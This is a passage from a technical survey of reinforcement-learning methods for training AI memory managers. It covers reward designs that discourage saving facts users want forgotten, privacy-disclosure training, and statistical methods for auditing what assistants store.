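"Valid" is 1 if the output has the right format and 0 otherwise, and ℓ is a length penalty between 0 and 1. An attempt that gets four of the five questions right gets a reward of 0.8 if its notes are a suitable length, but only 0.48 if ℓ is 0.5. For most types of note, a suitable length is roughly the length of the notes Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for the same session, so the manager can lose reward for writing too little or too much.

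MemBuilder also divides its memory into a user profile, events, facts and procedures. When the answers draw mostly on one of the last three, training gives extra weight to writes of that type. Accuracy on LoCoMo was highest when those writes got four times the normal weight.

The researchers tested whether frequent rewards helped by giving them for only some sessions. With a reward for every session, the manager answered 84.2% of LoCoMo's questions correctly. With a reward for one session in eight, it answered 80.9% correctly, slightly below its 81.7% before any reinforcement learning.

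*Fine-Mem* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also uses five questions for each chunk of text. GPT-4o-mini writes the questions, and the researchers accept only those that a second model can answer from the chunk alone. These questions test whether the manager stored the new information, and a separate set at the end tests whether that information is still in memory after later changes.

Frequent questions can lead the manager to keep too much, because any detail in a chunk might come up in its questions. When Ma and colleagues doubled the weight of the chunk questions, the average memory on one set of tests grew from 10,200 to 17,400 tokens and performance fell.

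### Tracing an answer back to its notes

Fine-Mem also shares out the reward for the final questions according to which notes the answering model retrieved. Each note carries a record of the step that wrote it. If there are n questions, s_j is the score on question j and M_j is the set of notes retrieved for it, then step t contributes

N_t = Σ s_j / (|M_j| · n)

with one term for each retrieved note that came from step t. If r_global is the average score on the final questions and T is the number of steps, the step earns

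r_t = (1 − β) · r_global / T + β · N_t

Suppose a manager processes four chats and the system then answers two questions. It gets the first right after retrieving one note from chat 1 and one from chat 3, and gets the second wrong. The overall score is 0.5, and N_t is 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25 for chats 1 and 3 and zero for chats 2 and 4. With β at 0.5, the writes in chats 1 and 3 receive 0.0625 + 0.125 = 0.1875 each, and those in chats 2 and 4 receive 0.0625 each. The four rewards still add up to the overall score of 0.5, so the method only changes how the total is divided.

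This is better than equal shares but still rough, because the system may not use every note it retrieves. If it retrieves ten notes and uses only one, all ten get equal credit.

In Ma and colleagues' tests, a version rewarded only for final answers averaged 0.627 over two benchmarks. Adding the chunk questions raised the average to 0.639, adding only the tracing lowered it to 0.622, and adding both raised it to 0.663. Tracing seems to help mainly when the manager also gets frequent feedback, though differences as small as 0.005 could be chance.

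*UNI-MEM* (Xia, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) assigns credit more precisely. Its manager learns to search the memory as well as write to it, so if one attempt answers correctly and another does not, the first may have written better notes or only searched better.

Xia and colleagues therefore alternate between training writing and training search. When they train writing, they skip the search. LoCoMo's labels show which messages contain the evidence for each question, so the system gives the notes from those messages directly to a fixed answer model. If the answer is right, the writes that produced those notes get credit, as do later writes that changed them. When they train search, every attempt uses the same store, and a failed search counts against the manager only if the store held enough to answer the question.

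GRPO then compares how different attempts handled the same message, instead of comparing whole conversations. From a starting accuracy of 76.6% on LoCoMo, ordinary GRPO applied to writing and searching together reached 77.0%, while the full method reached 81.0%.

The precision depends on labels that real chats don't have. To use this method on its users' conversations, a company would need a person or a model to write questions about those conversations and mark where the answers are.

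### Training in stages

The manager must make some good attempts before it can learn from them, but small models often write notes in the wrong format or use the wrong tool. Shen and colleagues therefore first trained MemBuilder to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Imitation alone raised accuracy on LoCoMo from 68.1% to 81.7%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 84.2%. Reinforcement learning without imitation reached 79.3%. About 85% of the improvement therefore came from copying a stronger model, although the final manager slightly outperformed Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 82.6%.

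Reinforcement learning also changed how the manager handled old information. In one example, a user who previously made coffee in a French press describes a new pour-over routine. The manager replaced the old method with the new one after imitation training alone, but kept both after reinforcement learning, so it could still answer a question about how the user made coffee before. Keeping both is sensible in this case, but the same behavior could preserve an old address or a former partner's name that the user would rather not have stored.

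In *Agentic Memory*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) train their system, AgeMem, with reinforcement learning in three progressive stages. AgeMem gives one model tools to store, retrieve, update, summarise and discard information, both in persistent memory and in the context of the current task. Training uses a step-by-step version of GRPO to handle rare and uneven rewards. AgeMem outperformed other memory systems on five benchmarks of long tasks, across several base models.

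Uni-Mem trains first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning that alternates between writing and searching. Its accuracy on LoCoMo was 83.6% after imitation and 88.8% after reinforcement learning. Most of this gain depended on switching frequently between the two skills. When the researchers trained writing for 32 updates in a row and then searching for 32, accuracy was only 83.8%.

### Rewarding the memory itself

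Scoring the memory by a later answer tests it on only one question and, if the answer is wrong, doesn't identify what was missing. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (October 2026), Qin, Zhang and colleagues instead compare the manager's changes with a reference version of what the memory should contain.

One benchmark follows invented users through 25 sessions each, in applications such as travel, shopping and finance. An assistant has to remember both facts about the user and procedures, such as the steps the user wants it to follow when posting an update for colleagues. Of the 360 tasks that involve using an application or producing a document, 303 require both kinds of memory. A change in the user's life can alter which procedure is right, so keeping facts and procedures in separate lists may not be enough.

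The researchers' system, PraxisMem, trains its manager with the reward

R = 0.8F + 0.1R_format + 0.1R_eff

F measures how well the manager's changes match the reference changes in content and location. It falls if the manager misses a change or writes notes that are not in the reference. For example, suppose the reference contains four changes, and the manager makes all four in the right places but also makes two others. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 4/6, so an ordinary F1 score would be 0.8. The other terms reward valid operations and discourage unnecessary actions and growth.

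If every attempt misses the same item, GRPO has no successful attempt to learn from. PraxisMem then uses a copy of the model that is shown the difference between the actual memory and the reference. This copy guides the manager where the mistake persists. The copy is needed only in training, so the finished manager works without a reference.

PraxisMem completed 40.8% of sessions, compared with 20.6% for the memory built into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On questions about what the assistant should remember, it succeeded in 55.0% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for Memory-R2, a successor to Memory-R1. PraxisMem had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own training set, though with different applications. In sessions that involved using applications, it succeeded 38% of the time, far behind the 84% achieved by an assistant with perfect memory.

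### How much of the improvement is better writing?

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the model that answers the questions varies. Memory-R1 used its own small answer agent, while MemBuilder used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Comparing each manager with its base model before training is more useful.

| System | Test | Answer model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
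| **Mem-α** | Seven tasks | Qwen3-32B | 0.389 | 0.619 |
| **Fine-Mem** | The same seven tasks | Qwen3-32B | 0.588 | 0.663 |
| **MemBuilder** | LoCoMo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.1% | 84.2% |
| **Uni-Mem** | LoCoMo | GPT-OSS-120B | 76.6% | 88.8% |

(Wang and colleagues give Mem-α's average as 0.642, but their seven scores average 0.619, which is also the figure that Ma and colleagues use.)

All four managers began as a version of Qwen3-4B, and all four improved. The first two rows also show how much depends on the design of the memory. In Mem-α, the model sorts information into three parts, while in Fine-Mem it keeps a single list. Before any training, the model scored 0.2 higher with Fine-Mem's list and prompt, nearly as much as Mem-α gained from training. On MemoryAgentBench, the untrained model with Fine-Mem's list scored 0.615, more than the trained Mem-α. Mem-α's training probably consisted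 partly of learning to use its complicated three-part memory.

The clearest evidence that writing itself improved comes from an experiment by Xia and colleagues. They tested each manager's way of searching on both the store written by the trained manager and the store written by the untrained one.

| Who wrote the notes | Untrained search | Trained search |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrained manager** | 76.6% | 81.1% |
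| **Trained manager** | 84.8% | 88.8% |

The trained manager's notes raised accuracy by about 8 points when the search was held constant. Better searching added 4 to 4.5 points. The answer model was the same throughout, so the 8-point gain must come from differences in the notes.

Larger models may need this training less. With the same tools, an untrained Qwen model of 27 billion parameters reached 87.1%, within two points of the trained 4-billion-parameter manager. An even larger one reached 85.9%. The training therefore makes a cheap model write about as well as an expensive one, which is valuable because a manager runs often. None of these studies trained a frontier model, so it is unclear how much the best assistants would gain.

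The tests also rely on questions that researchers or models wrote, mostly about invented people. These questions tend to have short, definite answers, like a date or the name of a pet, so they reveal little about whether remembering that Maya finds long replies tiring would help her assistant serve her. A manager trained on them may be better at storing facts for a quiz than at storing what improves everyday help.

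### Does any reward count against an unwelcome note?

None of the rewards in this table penalises a manager for saving something because the user would not want it saved.

| System | What earns a reward | What can make an extra note costly |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory-R1** | An exactly right answer | Only a wrong answer |
| **Mem-α** | Right answers, working tool calls, short memory, valid notes | Length, or a note in the wrong part of memory |
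| **MemBuilder** | Right answers about each session | Notes much longer than Claude's |
| **Fine-Mem** | Right answers after each chunk and at the end, valid format, short memory | Length |
| **Uni-Mem** | Right answers from the notes on relevant messages | Nothing, if no question concerns the message |
| **PraxisMem** | A match with the reference memory | Any note that is not in the reference |

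Yu and colleagues say AgeMem improves task performance, produces higher-quality memory and uses context more efficiently. They do not mention what users want left out of memory.

In the illustrative rule from earlier, B is the benefit of a welcome memory and C is the harm from an unwelcome one. A reward for right answers measures part of B, counts that benefit whether or not the user objects, and sets C to zero. Under this reward, the manager should save Maya's remark about her sister's depression if there is any real chance that a question will depend on it.

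Length penalties hardly change this. In one of Mem-α's training datasets, each example has about 100 questions and 12,000 tokens of text about a person's life. A ten-token note about the sister would reduce the reward by 0.05 × 10/12,000, or about 0.00004, while one more right answer would add 0.01. The note is worth saving if it has more than a 1 in 240 chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one. MemBuilder usually wouldn't penalize the same note, because it has no penalty for most types of memory until the total differs from Claude's by 200 tokens.

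Clutter makes useful notes harder to retrieve, which discourages the assistant from saving irrelevant notes but doesn't stop it from saving private ones. A diagnosis, for example, can be easy to retrieve and useful for several questions even if the user doesn't want it saved.

The sizes of the stores fit this reasoning. After training, Mem-α's memory averaged 7,900 tokens across its seven tasks, twice the untrained model's 3,900 and nearly three-quarters of the input. Fine-Mem's memory grew from 61,400 to 79,100 tokens across two benchmarks. Some of this growth is an improvement, because the untrained models had left out information they needed. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an untrained model reduced a conversation about buying a flat to a vague note about noise and amenities, and left the user summary empty.

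The prompts also encourage saving more. MemBuilder's prompt for the user profile tells the manager to extract "EVERY detail" about the user's preferences and personal information, and to go beyond what the user explicitly states. Mistral's rule, by contrast, forbids saving inferences. Fine-Mem's prompt asks for emotional context where available, and Mem-α's asks for dated records of what the user's friends did. People told Xu and colleagues that they wanted an assistant to forget certain subjects, including feelings and friends.

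The tests would not reveal the problem either. LoCoMo and LongMemEval include questions that the conversation cannot answer, but these detect made-up answers, not excessive storage. Yan and colleagues left out LoCoMo's unanswerable questions because they have no reference answers. Qin and colleagues' benchmark comes closest, since its precision score for memory questions falls when the assistant recalls things the question didn't call for. But that score measures relevance, and a fact can be relevant even if the user wanted it forgotten.

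PraxisMem's reward is also the easiest of these to adapt to discourage saving what a user does not want kept. If the reference memory left that information out, the manager would lose reward for saving it. The current references describe invented users' circumstances and procedures, but not their wishes about memory. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a persistent assistant may retain sensitive information, and recommend that real products handle data with consent and let users see and delete what the assistant keeps.

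## How could training teach an assistant what not to save?

Training that rewards only correct answers gives a memory manager no reason to leave out a private fact, even one the user has asked it not to keep. Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, come closer to penalising a bad save by including "traps", which are questions about text that should not be in memory, such as generic encouragement from the assistant. The manager does well on a trap only if the store holds no such record, and a separate penalty rises as the store grows. But traps make up only 5% of the questions about single passages, and they cover greetings, vague praise and filler. Other questions reward the manager for keeping casual personal details. The trained model averaged 55.5% across four memory frameworks, compared with 54.6% for Claude Opus 5. The researchers did not train a version without traps,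 so the results don't show how much the traps helped. Developers could use traps for private facts too, if they knew which facts users wanted left out.

### A reward that counts unwanted notes

One possible reward, offered here as a proposal and not a published method, is

R = Q − pW − aN

Q is the score on later questions, from 0 to 1. W is the number of notes the user would not want, and N is the number of times the assistant asks for permission. The developer chooses p, the penalty for each unwanted note, and a, the penalty for each request.

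Take the earlier example of GRPO, in which Maya mentions that fish is fine and the manager makes four attempts at updating her notes. Suppose the same message also mentions her sister's depression, which Maya has told the assistant not to save, and attempt A saves it anyway. With p at 1.5 and no questions asked, the results are:

| Attempt | What the manager does | Answer score | Penalty | Reward | Advantage |
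|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Updates the diet note and saves the sister's depression | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.15 |
| **B** | Adds "eats fish" and keeps the old note | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.61 |
| **C** | Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.23 |
| **D** | Deletes the note about her diet | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.23 |

The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.545. Without the penalty, A and B had the same advantage of +1. With it, training favours B, which answered correctly without the forbidden save.

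But the penalty has two side effects. GRPO assigns a single advantage to all of attempt A, so training also makes A's tidy update to the diet note less likely. Applying the penalty only to the offending write would avoid this. Training also discourages D less than before, even though deleting Maya's diet is still just as bad a mistake.

A larger penalty makes the second problem worse:

| Penalty | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of C and D |
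|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | +0.30 | +1.51 | −0.90 |
| **1.5** | −1.15 | +1.61 | −0.23 |
| **15** | −1.73 | +0.68 | +0.52 |

When p is 0.5, training still encourages the forbidden save (A). When p is 15, training encourages doing nothing and deleting useful notes (C and D) almost as strongly as answering correctly. In this group of attempts, p has to be above 2/3 to discourage A and below 2 to keep discouraging C and D.

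Most notes from real conversations never affect a test question, so saving one is less likely to raise the reward than in the example. If a note has a chance v of turning a wrong answer into a right one and a chance q of being unwelcome, saving it adds v − pq to the reward on average, where p is the penalty for an unwelcome note. With v at 0.05 and p at 1.5, saving the note raises the reward only if q is below about 0.03. The manager would learn to drop nearly any note that might be unwelcome, and a slightly higher penalty could teach it to save almost nothing.

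The penalty for asking a question, a, can also be set badly. If the simulated user in training always answers carefully and a is only 0.001, the manager does better by asking about this note than by saving it silently whenever q is above about 0.07%, so it would ask constantly. If a is 0.05 or more, asking about this note is never worthwhile. A developer would have to tune both numbers while watching how often the assistant saves, drops and asks. The simulated users should also approve some requests by reflex, as real people do, or the manager will learn to trust answers that nobody has thought about.

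### Training models what not to reveal

Researchers have already used a two-sided reward for the related decision of what to reveal in a message. For *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to generate about 700 tasks for an assistant with access to personal information. In one task, Sophia Morgan wants to book a restaurant for a private event. The restaurant needs her name, the date and the number of guests, but the assistant can also see a bank reference and notes about her diabetes.

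The model reasons about whether it would be appropriate to share each detail, then writes the message. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, a dissertation that includes this work, gives the reward as

R = share of required details included − share of restricted details included

with −1 for a response in the wrong format. A message containing every detail and a message containing none both earn zero, so neither extreme pays.

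After training with GRPO, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters included everything required and nothing restricted in 48.4% of test messages, up from 29.7%. A Mistral model of the same size improved from 24.5% to 73.4%. On PrivacyLens, a separate benchmark in which agents use tools such as email, the Qwen model's leak rate fell from 50.3% to 33.7% with no loss of helpfulness, whereas a prompt telling it to reason about appropriateness reduced the rate only to 44.8%.

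Lan then varied the weights of the two parts of the reward. When restricted details counted four times as much as required ones, the model kept out every restricted detail in 82.8% of messages and included every required one in 68.8%. With the weights reversed, both figures were 71.9%. The test set had only 73 examples, so small differences could be chance, but the model still included required details in most messages at both settings. One likely reason is that every task had details the message needed, whereas some conversations have nothing an assistant needs to save.

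*It Takes Two* used the same invented tasks to train a model both to share what the task needs and to withhold the rest. The model needed both goals, because it left out necessary details when trained only to withhold and revealed too much when trained only to share. The paper also found that Lan's reward helped little once memories had built up over many tasks. After 48 tasks, a small model trained with that reward had revealed about 21% of the details it should have withheld, compared with 26% before training.

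The reward also depends on matching exact words. For Sophia's medical notes, the restricted text is "Diabetes_Management_DrLee", so a message telling the restaurant that she is diabetic could go unpenalized. This would be a bigger weakness in memory training, because a memory manager normally paraphrases facts.

### PrivacyAlign: learning from human judgments

Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, used people's opinions instead of word lists. They used language models to invent 1,350 scenarios in which an agent with memories and tools writes a message, such as an email or post, and kept only those where models had revealed something sensitive. In one, a community organiser asks a foundation for $12,500 to run a health fair, and GPT-5.5's email mentions the organisation's bank balance.

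For each scenario, people marked whether each of two responses leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed, chose the better response and explained their choice. The dataset has 3,516 annotations from 599 people. Pairs of annotators agreed on 78.4% of the leak labels and 75.8% of the omission labels. The omission figure is weaker evidence of consistent labeling than it looks, because omissions were uncommon and two people who rarely marked any would agree most of the time.

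During training, a small model writes four new responses to a scenario. A frozen copy of the starting model compares these responses in pairs and scores each comparison from −2 to +2. Its prompt includes the annotators' comments on the two original responses. A response's reward is its average margin over the other three. The researchers deduct up to four points from very short responses, because a model could otherwise avoid leaks by writing almost nothing.

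The table shows results on 200 scenarios kept for testing.

| Model | Leaks | Omissions | Neither | Neither, with Lan's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | 63.0% → 40.8% | 49.4% → 51.9% | 18.9% → 27.3% | 24.1% |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 74.6% → 41.2% | 41.2% → 48.8% | 13.3% → 28.1% | 25.7% |
| **Nemotron-3-Nano-4B** | 56.1% → 28.6% | 53.4% → 51.2% | 19.1% → 32.6% | 21.9% |

Training greatly reduced leaks, but omissions rose noticeably in one of the three models. The AI judges that scored the test also read human annotations, so the test resembles the reward and may favour the trained models. This is less of a concern because the models also improved on PrivacyLens and CIMemories. They remain far behind GPT-5.5, which, without this training, neither leaked nor omitted anything in 63.2% of its responses.

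Tamber and colleagues also trained a separate reward model to predict the annotators' leak labels and preferences, but left out the omission labels because they were too sparse to learn from. Models trained with this reward leaked less than before but omitted something necessary in about 60% of responses. Memory training could easily have the same result, since people can point to a note they dislike but may never learn that the assistant failed to save a useful one.

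### From messages to memories

Lan's two-sided reward would be easy to adapt to memory writing. The required details would become the facts a user wants kept, and the restricted details would become the facts she wants left out. With stated preferences, AdaMem saved 93.6% of the wanted facts and 79.9% of the distractors, so its reward would be 0.936 − 0.799 ≈ 0.14. Saving everything would score 0 and a perfect memory would score 1, so training would strongly favor improvement.

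The labels would be harder to adapt, because a stranger can judge what a restaurant needs to know about Sophia but not whether Maya wants an assistant to remember her knee. PrivacyAlign's penalty for short responses would not transfer, because many conversations should produce no notes.

A model could also learn to leave secrets out of its messages while still saving them to memory. Training on disclosure teaches an assistant to choose what to share from the information it already has. *It Takes Two* evaluated only the final responses and did not examine possible leaks through memory updates.

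### Where would the labels come from?

The easiest labels to collect come from what users already do. A user who deletes a note probably doesn't want it, though she may only be clearing out a duplicate or a cancelled plan. The larger problem is the unwelcome notes that nobody deletes. Few of Xu and colleagues' participants found the memory page, and some people in their survey had done nothing because they did not know what would work.

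Suppose 5% of notes are unwelcome, and one user in ten checks her notes and deletes every one she dislikes. Users would then delete only 0.5% of notes. A developer who treated untouched notes as good examples would mislabel the other nine-tenths of the unwelcome notes and train the manager to save more like them. Leaving untouched notes unlabelled would be safer.

Learning from deletions also conflicts with honouring them, because to train on a deleted note, a company has to keep a copy of something the user wanted gone. It could record only the note's category, such as health, but then the manager would not learn why one health note was unwelcome when others were fine.

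A correction shows that a note is false or out of date, but not whether it should have been saved at all. A user who corrects "has depression" to "was tired that week" may not want either version kept. Corrections are still valuable, because training on answers alone can miss them. In an example from *CMI-Mem* (2026), a user first believes that a Starbucks reward level takes 125 stars and later corrects this to 120. A memory manager trained only on answers kept 125, while one with an extra reward for each memory action stored 120.

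Evidence of missed saves is rare, and users provide some of it when they override a block. In FENCE, however, an override covers the whole conversation, so it doesn't identify which fact the user wanted saved. A user who never notices a block may also appear to agree with it.

Requests such as "remember this" are good evidence of what people want kept, but there are few of them. Dash and colleagues found 84, and these may include requests to remove something, because the search terms included "forget". Zaman and Hoque had to use strict search settings because looser ones treated questions like "do you remember the news?" as commands. Even perfect detection would miss what users expect an assistant to remember without being told.

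A company could instead ask users to rate their own notes. This would give the most direct labels, but people will rate only a limited number of notes and may change their minds. Questions about sensitive notes can also be intrusive. Xu and colleagues didn't make participants repeat their sensitive messages, so their survey provides categories of regret but no messages to train a model on. The survey's answers alone also wouldn't teach a manager to save anything.

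A model can apply written principles to any number of candidate notes and decide for each whether to penalise the manager. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to comply with established privacy and safety standards. Labels based on written principles are consistent, and outsiders can inspect the principles. But the manager learns the labelling model's mistakes. In the earlier estimate for rare categories, only about a quarter of a good classifier's flags were correct, so most of the penalties would fall on notes outside the category. The principles also don't account for a person who wants her religion remembered or her favourite bar forgotten.

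Whatever the source, a person or a program has to read the sensitive material to label it. Tamber and colleagues invented their scenarios because collecting and sharing real ones would violate people's privacy. Zaman and Hoque used real chats, but had software replace names, places and phone numbers before they analysed the text with an open model run offline. A developer could combine these approaches by training mainly on invented conversations and checking that they are realistic against a small number of volunteers' real notes.

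### One policy for everyone, or one for each user?

Xu and colleagues call for shared policies on what AI should not remember, so that protection does not depend on each person deleting memories afterwards. A policy trained for everyone protects people who never open their settings, and developers can test it on labels from many users. It can also protect people who don't use the assistant. For example, whether the assistant stores Maya's friend's diagnosis should not depend only on Maya's preferences.

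A shared policy applies the same rules to everyone, even where people reasonably differ, which is the case for adapting to each user. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can hide legitimate disagreement about privacy, and their annotators were all fluent in English. If 70% of users welcome notes about religion and 30% object, a manager trained on everyone's labels may learn to save such notes for all users. Lan notes that norms also change over time, and suggests putting each user's or organisation's rules in the model's prompt or changing the lists behind the reward.

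Adapting to individual users has drawbacks. A new user has given no feedback, and AdaMem was much less accurate at inferring preferences from behaviour than at learning stated ones. A detailed personal policy can also contain sensitive information, since an instruction like "leave out anything about her miscarriage" records the miscarriage.

The two positions can be combined, and Xu and colleagues let users choose which categories FENCE protects. A developer could train one manager on many simulated users with different written settings, and count a note in W only if it breaks that user's settings. Saving a remark about religion would then count against the manager with one user and help it with another, so the manager would have to follow each user's settings instead of learning an average. This would target AdaMem's failure to apply policies it had learned correctly. Saving a few kinds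 of information, such as passport numbers, could carry a penalty for every user.

Feedback could then adjust the settings, with more evidence needed to increase saving than to reduce it. If Maya deletes two notes about her family, the assistant could reasonably become more careful about that subject without asking her. But it should not start saving more about her family just because she has stopped deleting notes.

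## How can memory writing be checked against what users expect?

A developer who trains a memory manager to follow each user's settings must still check that it does. Someone outside the company can run much the same audit with less access, for example to check whether an assistant really leaves out health information. In either case, the auditors state the policy as claims that could prove false, collect conversations that test those claims, and record what the assistant writes. They then ask the users concerned to judge each save and omission, and report the errors by category and by group of users.

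### From a policy to claims

Companies' help pages contain many statements that an auditor can test. The first three claims below come from Anthropic and the last from OpenAI.

| Claim | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude does not store health topics by default** | With the sensitive-topics setting off, mention an illness while asking for something else | A note about the illness in Claude's list of topics or in the data export |
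| **Turning the setting on does not save earlier remarks** | Mention an illness, then turn the setting on | A note about the earlier remark |
| **Claude shows a notice at each sensitive save** | Turn the setting on and mention ten sensitive facts | More sensitive saves than notices |
| **Temporary chats do not create memories in ChatGPT** | Mention an unusual fact in a temporary chat | ChatGPT knows the fact in a later chat |

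Other claims are hard to test from outside. For example, OpenAI says it deletes what ChatGPT remembered from past chats on a 30-day schedule once the user turns off the chat history setting. While the setting is off, ChatGPT should not use that information, whether or not it has been deleted. If the user turns the setting back on, ChatGPT may learn the same facts again.

Some policy wording is too vague to test as it stands. Anthropic's list of sensitive topics ends with "other similar areas", so an auditor has to decide in advance whether a debt or a divorce counts. Vague policies are also easier to pass. OpenAI's current help page lists no categories that ChatGPT leaves out, so ChatGPT cannot break a rule of that kind, even when users dislike what it saves. An audit should therefore report separately whether the assistant followed its maker's rules and whether it did what its users wanted.

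*AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper about memory shared between users, shows how specific a written rule can be. Its checklist for people reviewing test data allows a memory to contain only what the user explicitly provided. A general question, such as how to write a loop in Python, should produce no memory, and a request to delete something that isn't stored should change nothing. Reviewers can check whether each rule was followed without guessing how the user feels. The checklist helps less when the user has explicitly stated a true and useful fact but would rather the assistant forgot it.

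### Whose conversations, and who judges them?

Donated chat histories show what people tell an assistant, but ChatGPT's download files no longer seem to include memory entries. Scripted conversations on test accounts avoid that problem. They also suit tests of the hard limits, because no one has to enter real sensitive data such as a passport number. But they don't show whether real users would want a note saved, so an auditor also needs volunteers. Ideally, a tool on the volunteers' own devices would record what the assistant has stored before and after each chat. They could then rate the notes and send back the ratings without sharing the text.

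An auditor can check a list of separate memories by looking for new, changed and missing items. If the assistant instead rewrites a summary in the background, it is safer to hold one conversation, wait for the update and compare the summary with the previous version, because after several conversations the auditor can't tell which one caused a change. OpenAI lets some users switch between its newer memory and the older list, so an auditor could test both with the same script.

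Each volunteer should see a mix of saved and unsaved facts from her own conversations before she learns which ones the assistant kept. Otherwise she may just approve whatever it did. For each fact, she says whether she would want it remembered, would not mind, would object, or would want to be asked first. The "would not mind" option distinguishes useless saves, such as a pointless note about a font, from saves she objects to. Some questions are worth repeating a few days later, since people's preferences about memory can be unstable.

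Notes about other people, such as the friend whose diagnosis Maya mentioned, need a second reviewer who follows a written rule. Otherwise the audit will pass a note because the user was happy with it, even though the note is about someone else.

### What to count

Four measures cover most of what an assistant can get wrong:

- **Wanted facts kept** is the number of wanted facts the assistant saved, divided by all the wanted facts in the conversations.
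- **Unwanted facts left out** is the number of unwanted facts it did not save, divided by all the unwanted facts.
- **Needed questions** is the number of questions the user wanted to be asked, divided by all the questions the assistant asked.
- **Successful deletions** is the number of deletion requests after which the fact was gone and the rest of the memory was intact, divided by all such requests.

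The first two measures should be read together, because an assistant that saves everything scores 100% on wanted facts kept and zero on unwanted facts left out. AdaMem came fairly close to that, with 93.6% and 20.1%. An assistant that asks very few questions can still score 100% on needed questions if those few are sensible, so the auditor should also count the times a user wanted a question and didn't get one.

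Averages can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose volunteers label 400 facts as wanted and 600 as unwanted, with these results:

| Category | Wanted facts kept | Unwanted facts left out |
|---|---|---|
| **Work and hobbies** | 270 of 300 (90%) | 460 of 500 (92%) |
| **Health** | 30 of 50 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| **Family** | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| **All** | 340 of 400 (85%) | 520 of 600 (87%) |

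The overall figures look respectable, but the assistant saved 30 of the 50 family facts that people wanted left out. It was too cautious about health, failing to save 20 of the 50 facts they wanted kept. Changing a single threshold for all topics would fix one of these problems and make the other worse.

The same applies to groups of users. A filter that works well in English may miss the same remark in Hindi or Urdu. Detecting such differences takes a lot of data. If the assistant saves 5% of unwanted facts for one group and 10% for another, an auditor needs roughly 430 unwanted facts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

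### How many cases are enough?

Suppose an auditor checks 300 cases in which Claude should not have saved something, and finds no forbidden saves. The true rate could still be about 1%. If each case has a probability p of a forbidden save and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

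p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Relevant cases with no forbidden save | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| **30** | 9.5% |
| **300** | 1.0% |
| **1,000** | 0.3% |
| **3,000** | 0.1% |

Whether 1% is low enough depends on scale. If an assistant's users mention a protected fact a million times a day, a 1% rate would result in 10,000 forbidden saves a day.

Only cases that test a rule count toward the sample for that rule. If one conversation in 50 mentions the user's health, an auditor needs about 15,000 ordinary conversations to find 300 that test the rule on health, which is a good reason to use scripts as well. If the 300 cases are spread evenly over ten sensitive categories, each has only 30, and finding no forbidden saves is still consistent with a rate of 9.5% in any one category. A single forbidden save in 300 cases raises the upper limit on the rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

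The cases also have to be reasonably independent. An auditor learns less from thirty remarks by each of ten people than from one remark by each of 300, because a person tends to phrase things in similar ways. If remarks by the same person have a modest correlation of 0.1, the 300 cases are equivalent to only about 77 independent ones (300 divided by 1 + 29 × 0.1), and the limit rises to nearly 4%.

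An audit can miss failures in kinds of conversation that the auditor left out of the sample. For example, an assistant might pass 1,000 tests with typed remarks and then save a diagnosis from an uploaded letter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that finding no failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Changing one detail

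A paired test can show what else an assistant leaves out of memory when it avoids saving sensitive details, which a count of forbidden saves can't. The test runs the same conversation twice and changes only the sensitive attribute. In one version, the user writes, "I'm busy on Tuesday evenings because of my pottery class. Can you plan three gym sessions a week?" In the other, the pottery class becomes a support group for depression.

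Under Claude's default rules, both versions could reasonably produce a note that the user is busy on Tuesday evenings, but neither should produce a note about depression. Suppose an auditor runs 200 such pairs, each with a different activity and request, and counts how often the assistant saves the harmless scheduling fact:

| | Saved in the sensitive version | Not saved in the sensitive version |
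|---|---|---|
| **Saved in the neutral version** | 120 | 50 |
| **Not saved in the neutral version** | 10 | 20 |

The assistant saved the scheduling fact in 170 of the neutral conversations (85%) but only 130 of the sensitive ones (65%). The outcomes differed in 60 pairs. In 50 of them, the assistant saved the fact only in the neutral conversation, and in the other 10, only in the sensitive one. If the sensitive detail made no difference, these pairs should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split this lopsided less than once in a million tries. This assistant has been dropping useful facts because they appear alongside sensitive details. The auditor would separately count the notes that mention depression. If there were six, the rate of forbidden saves would be 3%.

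Paired tests can also show whether an assistant treats groups of users alike. A man could mention his wife in one version and his husband in the other. If the assistant saves the wife's name but leaves out the husband's, gay users have to repeat themselves more than straight ones. Saving both names treats the users equally but also records each man's likely sexual orientation.

Models vary from one run to the next, so the auditor should use a fresh account for each run and repeat each version several times. Comparing some neutral versions with repeat runs of themselves shows how many differences arise by chance.

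### What existing tests measure

*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) inspects the memory itself, using 3,065 invented histories containing nearly 51,000 conversations in total. People checked which notes each conversation should add, change or remove. The researchers scored 20 models on these updates and on later questions.

| Model | Saved notes that were correct | Needed notes saved | Questions answered correctly | Questions declined |
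|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kimi K3** | 58% | 19% | 75% | 9% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 57% | 13% | 70% | 12% |
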